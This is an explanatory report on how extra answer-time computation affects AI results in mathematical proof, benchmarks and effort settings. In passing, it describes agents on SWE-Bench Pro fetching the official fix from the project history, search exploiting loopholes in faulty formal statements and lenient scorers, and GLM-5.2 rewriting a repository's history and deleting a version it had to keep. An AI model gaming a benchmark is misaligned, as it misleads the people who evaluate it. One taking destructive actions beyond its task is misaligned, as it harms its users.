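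Building on earlier versions can greatly reduce the number of proposals a search needs. Suppose a program needs 15 improvements, and the model has a 1% chance of finding the next one with each proposal. If the evaluator detects each improvement, the search takes about 1,500 proposals. If the model had to find all 15 in a single proposal, it would take about $10^{30}$ proposals, roughly as many as the blind search for a 100-bit answer. The reduction is possible only if each intermediate version scores better than the one before, or at least well enough to stay in the pool.

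Tests of AlphaEvolve with parts removed support this. Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the experiments, reports that results got much worse when the model always started from the original program instead of from earlier successes. The number of attempts alone therefore doesn't explain the gains. Even with a good evaluator, results also got worse when the system used only small language models, when the prompts contained less background, and when the model could change only one function instead of the whole file.

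### Open problems

Google DeepMind later combined both methods in AlphaProof Nexus. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), the system evolves a pool of proof sketches, which are Lean files with gaps marked "sorry". Gemini 3.1 Pro revises the sketches and can send individual gaps to AlphaProof. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps left and passes the final check.

The Decoder reports that AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried and proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for every problem it tried, each of the nine Erdős solutions cost about $12,000 once the failures are included. A much simpler loop, in which a model wrote proofs and Lean checked them, solved the same nine problems, as *Eureka* notes, but cost more on the hardest ones.

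Much larger results followed. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that, under the equations that describe the motion of fluids, a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force acting on it can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This settled one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each.

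According to the disclosed figures, a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof. The agents were copies of the model that could run code and exchange messages. They worked in parallel for about 88 hours and wrote some 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent. OpenAI's attempts at other problems brought the total to about 300 billion. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The 130 billion would cost $6.5 million at that price, though the internal model's actual cost is unknown.

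These figures don't show how much of the achievement came from answer-time computation. OpenAI started the project because a new internal model had done unusually well on its tests, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through. Its staff also moved agents from other problems to this one and passed useful ideas between groups. OpenAI doesn't report trying the same problem with fewer agents, or with an older model given as many tokens.

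A smaller result from the same project suggests that the model itself mattered a lot. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

The project may also have benefited from other people's work. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. The rumours turned out to be about work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution used a similar method to theirs, and that Buckmaster accused the company of adopting it. OpenAI denies this and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

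In this project, Lean certified the answer, but nothing in OpenAI's account shows that it guided the search, as it did in AlphaProof. OpenAI mentions Lean only in describing what happened after the agents found their solution, when GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

Other results needed far less computation. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* accompanied a large set of new theorems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. That average covers the published results, so the total computation per success also depends on how many problems the model tried and failed to solve. OpenAI also released statistics on how many problems were attempted.

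In November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, with millions of lines of Lean. The groups that maintain the proof assistant Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, have verified the proof, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Without a proof assistant, nobody could yet have known that the proof was correct, because reading it at two minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take almost three years.

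Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power the work used. We therefore cannot tell how much of the proof is due to the model's training, to computation at answer time, or to Alpöge.

### Proving the wrong thing

Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the question people meant to ask. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0 and (2 − 3) + 3 is 3. Someone who overlooks this when translating a problem into Lean can turn a true statement into a false one, or a hard problem into a trivial one. MiniF2F, a standard benchmark, contained translation errors that researchers later corrected.

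More search makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose a faulty translation has a loophole that the model finds on 1% of attempts, while it finds a real proof on only 0.01%. The first proof that Lean accepts will then use the loophole 99% of the time. Such a proof is valid for the faulty translation, but it is a false positive for the person asking because it doesn't prove the original statement.

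Someone therefore has to check the statement separately. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which constructs a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) first examines whether the Lean statement matches the usual conjecture without hidden assumptions. It also matters which results the Lean proof covers. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the proof covers one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI's six papers also argue that there are infinitely many such spaces, but the Lean proof does not cover that claim.

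The software around a checker can have faults too. Kripner and Straka found that a program for communicating with Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they checked every proof again as a separate Lean file. Time limits can also cause a checker to reject valid proofs. *h1* (2026) describes a prover that made 16 attempts at each of several Erdős problems, and Lean ran out of time on all 16 attempts at problem 125. This is unusual, since in *Eureka*'s runs checking took only 9% of the time and the model's writing took 86%.

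Evaluators that give scores are easier to exploit. Suppose the task is to fit as many circles as possible into a square, and the evaluator ignores overlaps below a certain size to allow for rounding. Programs that overlap the circles slightly will score higher, and evolutionary search will build on them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. This outside help contributed to the results, but counts of tokens or attempts don't include it.

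Some problems have no useful score for partial solutions. A proof with one gap may be nearly finished, or the gap may be as hard to prove as the original theorem, so the number of gaps doesn't show how much work remains. If no partial solution scores better than another, evolutionary search has no basis for choosing which to improve and does no better than separate attempts. AlphaProof creates intermediate successes by training on easier variants of the target problem, but only if it can find variants that are both provable and relevant to the target.

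## Frontier models with budgets of millions of tokens

OpenAI's agents wrote about 13 million tokens each on the Navier–Stokes problem, but OpenAI has not reported how they would have done with less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how scores change with budgets of that size. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used 12 leading models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six of them, three versions each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, took the five main benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the average gain from raising the usual budget to the study's limit:

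| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | expert mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many subjects | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | command-line work | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | changes to software projects | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
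| HealthBench | medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The other two benchmarks test cybersecurity skills. AISI had already run them on a partly different set of models, with limits of 50 and 100 million tokens.

### Inside a run

Each model made ten separate runs at every task in the main benchmarks. A run went like this:

1. The model worked on the task, with a command line and Python where the benchmark provides them. The medical and exam questions came without tools.
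2. When the text of the run passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary, which replaced the earlier part.
3. The model could submit an answer at any time. A standard message then invited it to improve the answer or try something quite different, up to 999 times.
4. The run ended when the budget ran out or when another model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

In five of the ten runs, the software confirmed only that the model's answer had been saved. In the other five, it reported whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the software reported the score.

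These budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent rereads its history each time it acts. If that history is 100,000 tokens long, a hundred actions use 10 million tokens, nearly all of them for rereading. New reasoning may therefore be only a small fraction of the total.

The scoring also favours long runs. A run got credit from its first correct submission onward, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Scores therefore could not fall as runs got longer, and the main results could not have shown any harm from longer runs. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, scores were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often made a good answer worse, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

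### What the larger budgets bought

The gains in the table are hard to compare because the budgets grew by different factors, from about 1.4-fold on TerminalBench to 625-fold on HealthBench. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gains are roughly 12 points on FrontierMath, 9 on TerminalBench, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench. So TerminalBench's gain is small mostly because its budget grew so little. All six models were still improving on that benchmark at 10 million tokens.

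The size of the gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Testers of these benchmarks already allow budgets large enough to capture most of that gain.

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. It is based on 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is between one and two problems, and the researchers report a spread of ±11 points. The problems are also public, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

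On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including missing medical knowledge that further reasoning would not supply and a grading method that does not separate good answers from better ones. Yet when models were allowed further submissions, the share of runs that reached a set score rose by 14 percentage points, with almost all of the gain coming within three submissions. This need not contradict the levelling off, since three short answers may fit within the usual budget.

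### Telling the model it is wrong

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' first submission was right about a quarter of the time. Later submissions added 9.3 percentage points without feedback. With feedback, they added 25.2, bringing the total to about half.

Without feedback, 98% of the runs on this benchmark ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Telling the model that an answer is wrong gives it a reason to try another, but also helps it narrow down the right answer. In the fire station example, a model that knows nothing about the address would find the number within 200 submissions if someone marked each guess. The researchers removed multiple-choice questions to prevent this kind of elimination, but some of the remaining questions may have few plausible answers. Reaching 90% of the gain took 13 submissions, so at least some of the gain probably came from the model working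 through a list of candidates.

GPT-4o-mini marked the answers, so each extra submission was also another chance for a wrong answer to pass. McFadyen and colleagues checked that unreliable marking does not explain the gains from separate runs on this benchmark.

Feedback helped much less on the other benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, further submissions added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On the remaining three, feedback made no statistically significant difference to the final success rate. Models can find some of their own mistakes on FrontierMath and TerminalBench by running code, which may leave less for feedback to add. They had no other source of correction for the exam questions, and most people who need answers to such questions wouldn't have one either.

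### One long run or ten short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens can pay for one long run or for ten separate runs of a million tokens each. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that a run has succeeded by the time it has used *t* tokens. With a total budget *B*, the long run succeeds with probability *F*(*B*), and at least one of the ten short runs succeeds with probability

$$1-\big(1-F(B/10)\big)^{10}$$

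If a run never gets closer to the answer, its chance of succeeding in the next thousand tokens stays the same however long it has run. Its chance of succeeding within $t$ tokens is then $F(t) = 1-e^{-\lambda t}$ for some constant $\lambda$, and a budget of $B$ tokens gives the same chance of success, $1-e^{-\lambda B}$, whether it is spent on one run or split among several. Splitting the budget helps if long runs get stuck, and it hurts if they build on their earlier work.

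For example, if each short run has a 10% chance of success, ten runs have a 65% chance of at least one success. A long run that tends to stick with a bad approach might succeed only 40% of the time, while one that accumulates useful partial results might succeed 80% of the time. If the task can't be done in under 2 million tokens, ten runs of a million each will all fail.

McFadyen and colleagues estimated both options from the recorded runs, averaging over the six models:

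| Benchmark | One long run | At least one of ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

The exam and medical questions need little work before a first answer, so starting new runs helps even at small budgets. Software and mathematics tasks need much more work first, and ten runs did better only near the largest budgets tested. The 50.1% on HealthBench is partly an artefact of the scoring, which counted a run as a success if its best score reached the median score of all runs.

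The right-hand results measure coverage, so they hold in practice only if someone can recognise the successful run. This is least realistic on HealthBench, where splitting helped most, because grading an answer takes a list of criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation, and a patient asking the question has no such list. On the software benchmarks, a user may well have tests, but splitting gained only 3 to 6 points. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among submissions recovered much of what ordinary scoring loses on some benchmarks. The long run has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it got credit if any of its submissions was correct.

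Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the token budget into separate runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. Perhaps these models keep making progress for longer. They also solve more tasks in a single run, which leaves fewer for a fresh start to solve. With only six models, these trends could be due to chance. Even a trend as strong as the one on TerminalBench, the strongest of the five, would appear in about 6% of random orderings of the models, counting trends in either direction.

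### Longer tasks

McFadyen and colleagues compared how newer and older models use large budgets, task by task. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it, which excludes single lucky successes. On the five main benchmarks and one of the cybersecurity sets, later models always had more tasks within reach. They solved those tasks more reliably on five of the six, and with fewer tokens on four. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. The evaluation group METR (2026) similarly thinks that new models make the most difference at high spending, where they reach scores that were almost impossible for an earlier model, however much was spent. However, AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

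AISI measures the effect of the budget by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range. Progress also appears faster at the larger budget, where the trend in the best models' horizon over the past year was about 60% steeper than at the smaller one.

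A fixed budget shortens the horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens used in any successful run increased with the time the task takes people. AISI describes the relation as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but its examples suggest a steeper one. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a week's work takes billions, so the tokens increase about a millionfold while the working time, at 40 hours a week, increases 2,400-fold.

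Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why spending on answers rises. One is that models complete larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. The other is that models spend more on the same task, relative to what a person would cost. Computation makes up for a lack of ability only in the second case. The first reason probably explains much of the increase in time horizon from 2 hours to 14. An agent that has to stop after 2.5 million tokens may not have finished, just as an expert with two hours could not finish a day's work. But the token budget also grew faster than the work, from 1.25 million tokens per hour of human time at the shorter horizon to about 3.6 million at the longer one, so using more tokens for the same amount of work could account for part of the gain.

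### Past the length of training

A model that learns to reason through reinforcement learning also works within a token budget during training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, asks what happens when users exceed that budget. If a model never used more than 100,000 tokens on a training task, its answers may stop improving beyond that point, or they may keep improving up to a million tokens, which Tillman calls *compute extrapolation*.

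One extremely long practice task could shift this boundary without teaching the model much. Tillman therefore sets it at the amount of computation *N* for which tasks using at most *N* each account for 99% of all training computation. Two numbers describe what happens beyond *N*. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which improvement stops. The slope is the actual improvement beyond *N* divided by the improvement the earlier trend predicts. For example, if a model scores 60% at *N* and 65% at ten times *N*, where the trend predicts 70%, the slope is 0.5.

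Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could extrapolate little or not at all, and that developers began to master extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. If that is right, developers can get a model to do more than they trained it to do, and tests with modest token budgets won't show this.

This claim is hard to test because developers don't publish *N*. AISI's curves rise well past a million tokens, but Anthropic and OpenAI may have trained their models on tasks of that length. The summaries also kept the history from growing far beyond 130,000 tokens, and each call allowed at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning, so a run of 10 million tokens consisted of pieces that could each have resembled training.

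A rising curve is also weak evidence because repeated attempts can produce one without any such skill. The small Llama models' coverage rose through 10,000 attempts, although nobody had trained them to use that much computation on a problem. Scores can rise for the same reason when a run allows hundreds of submissions and is credited if any is right. A fairer test would compare one run much longer than *N* with several separate runs of length *N* that use the same total number of tokens. AISI's comparison of long and short runs comes close to this. On FrontierMath, the three models that did better with one run of 10 million tokens than with ten runs of a million must have used the extra length for something more than fresh starts. But the comparison used only 12 problems, and a million tokens may be much more or much less than *N*.

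Longer runs are better evidence of extrapolation, because a developer is less likely to have trained on many tasks of the same size. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on this benchmark to make progress that earlier models could not. Training on many billion-token tasks would be very expensive, so some extrapolation seems likely. The model can also compare its version with the original as it works, and Tillman expects extrapolation to work best where incremental progress is easy to recognise.

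Ruiloba Portilla found that the largest useful budget has grown over time. This fits Tillman's account, but the budget would also have grown if developers had trained on longer tasks. The same data are evidence against very high ceilings, because scores levelled off in every period. Tillman believes many cases will turn out to have no ceiling, or one between a thousand and a million times *N*.

### Agents in a two-week contest

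AI agents levelled off on a task from a 2022 programming contest, while people kept improving. Contestants in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014 had two weeks to write a program that places dots and rectangles on a grid for the highest possible score. No best solution is known, so there was always room for improvement. In 2026, researchers gave the task to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, each working through its developer's coding agent. Each agent had five 24-hour runs, in which it could submit programs, see their scores and revise them.

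The researchers judged the agents against what repeated sampling would achieve. Suppose two contestants draw attempts from the same pool, one making $k_a$ attempts and the other $k_b$, and the better best score wins. Any of the attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first contestant wins with probability

$$\frac{k_a}{k_a+k_b}$$

With pure repetition, every doubling of attempts therefore gives odds of two to one, or 120 more points on the Elo scale used for Go programs. An agent that learns from its earlier attempts should gain more.

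Both agents improved quickly in the first few hours but had nearly stopped improving by the end of the day, after as many as 100 million tokens in a single run. By then they were gaining less than repetition would have given them. The best human contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days and finished far ahead. In the later stages, they were gaining more than repetition would have given them.

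The comparison somewhat favors people, because the human groups were the top 10 and top 50 in the final standings. This selects contestants who kept improving to the end, while every agent run counted. The comparison also covers only one contest. But the selection can't explain why the agents fell below their own repetition line. In this contest, at least, a user with more tokens to use after the first day would probably have done better to start new runs than to continue the old ones.

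### Turning up the effort

Most users choose an *effort level*, such as low, medium or high, rather than set a token budget. The level influences how much a model does before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, from July 2026, have five or six levels each (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). According to Anthropic, raising the level makes Claude think for longer, use tools more and check more of its work.

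*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at each of their effort levels. Models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort but failed some they had solved at lower effort. On TerminalBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort. At the higher setting, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before.

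That drop could easily be chance, so it is not evidence that the extra effort did harm. The models had one run per task at each level, and a task with a 50% success rate has a one-in-four chance of succeeding on one run and failing on the next even if nothing changes. With 26 such tasks, two sets of runs at the same setting would differ on 13 tasks on average, the number seen here. If the setting made no difference, those 13 would split at least as unevenly as eight to five 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, and in a separate test with four runs per task they found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. The results on these tasks provide no evidence of a benefit from the last increase.

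FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* reports similar results for more than 150 web research tasks. GPT-5 scored 49.6% at low effort and 48.1% at high effort, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 53.1% to 55.0%. These differences amount to about three tasks, so they too may be due to chance. High effort clearly cost more, at 1.6 times as much for GPT-5 and 2.3 times as much for Opus.

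Sun and colleagues isolated the cost of higher effort by looking only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on these tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high, because it made 28 calls instead of 15 and reread a longer history at each. Turning reasoning off sometimes raised the cost too. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller version, made about 22 calls per task with reasoning off, compared with 5 at low effort, and cost over four times as much.

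Effort also changed how models worked. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) finds that at higher effort, agents can spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from information they already have, and more on fetching information, checking and recovering from errors. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents sometimes fetched the answer itself, because the benchmark's original project files include the history of later changes, which contains the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra-high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%. All eight models did worse at their highest effort level without the history, so part of the apparent benefit of computation on this benchmark comes from finding the existing solution.

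Extra checking did not reliably help, because a model can check the wrong thing. One TerminalBench task was to remove sensitive data from a software project. GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort level. At maximum effort it checked more, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a version that had to stay.

Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and raising it only when a check shows that the answer is wrong. This matched or beat permanent maximum effort for every model and benchmark. An accurate check almost guarantees that result, because any task that fails at lower effort is eventually tried at maximum effort. The main advantage is that this approach cost less for most of the proprietary models. Without a check, a user can't tell which answers need another attempt at higher effort. Asking the model to choose its own effort level did not solve this, because models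 could not reliably judge from a task's description how much effort it would need.
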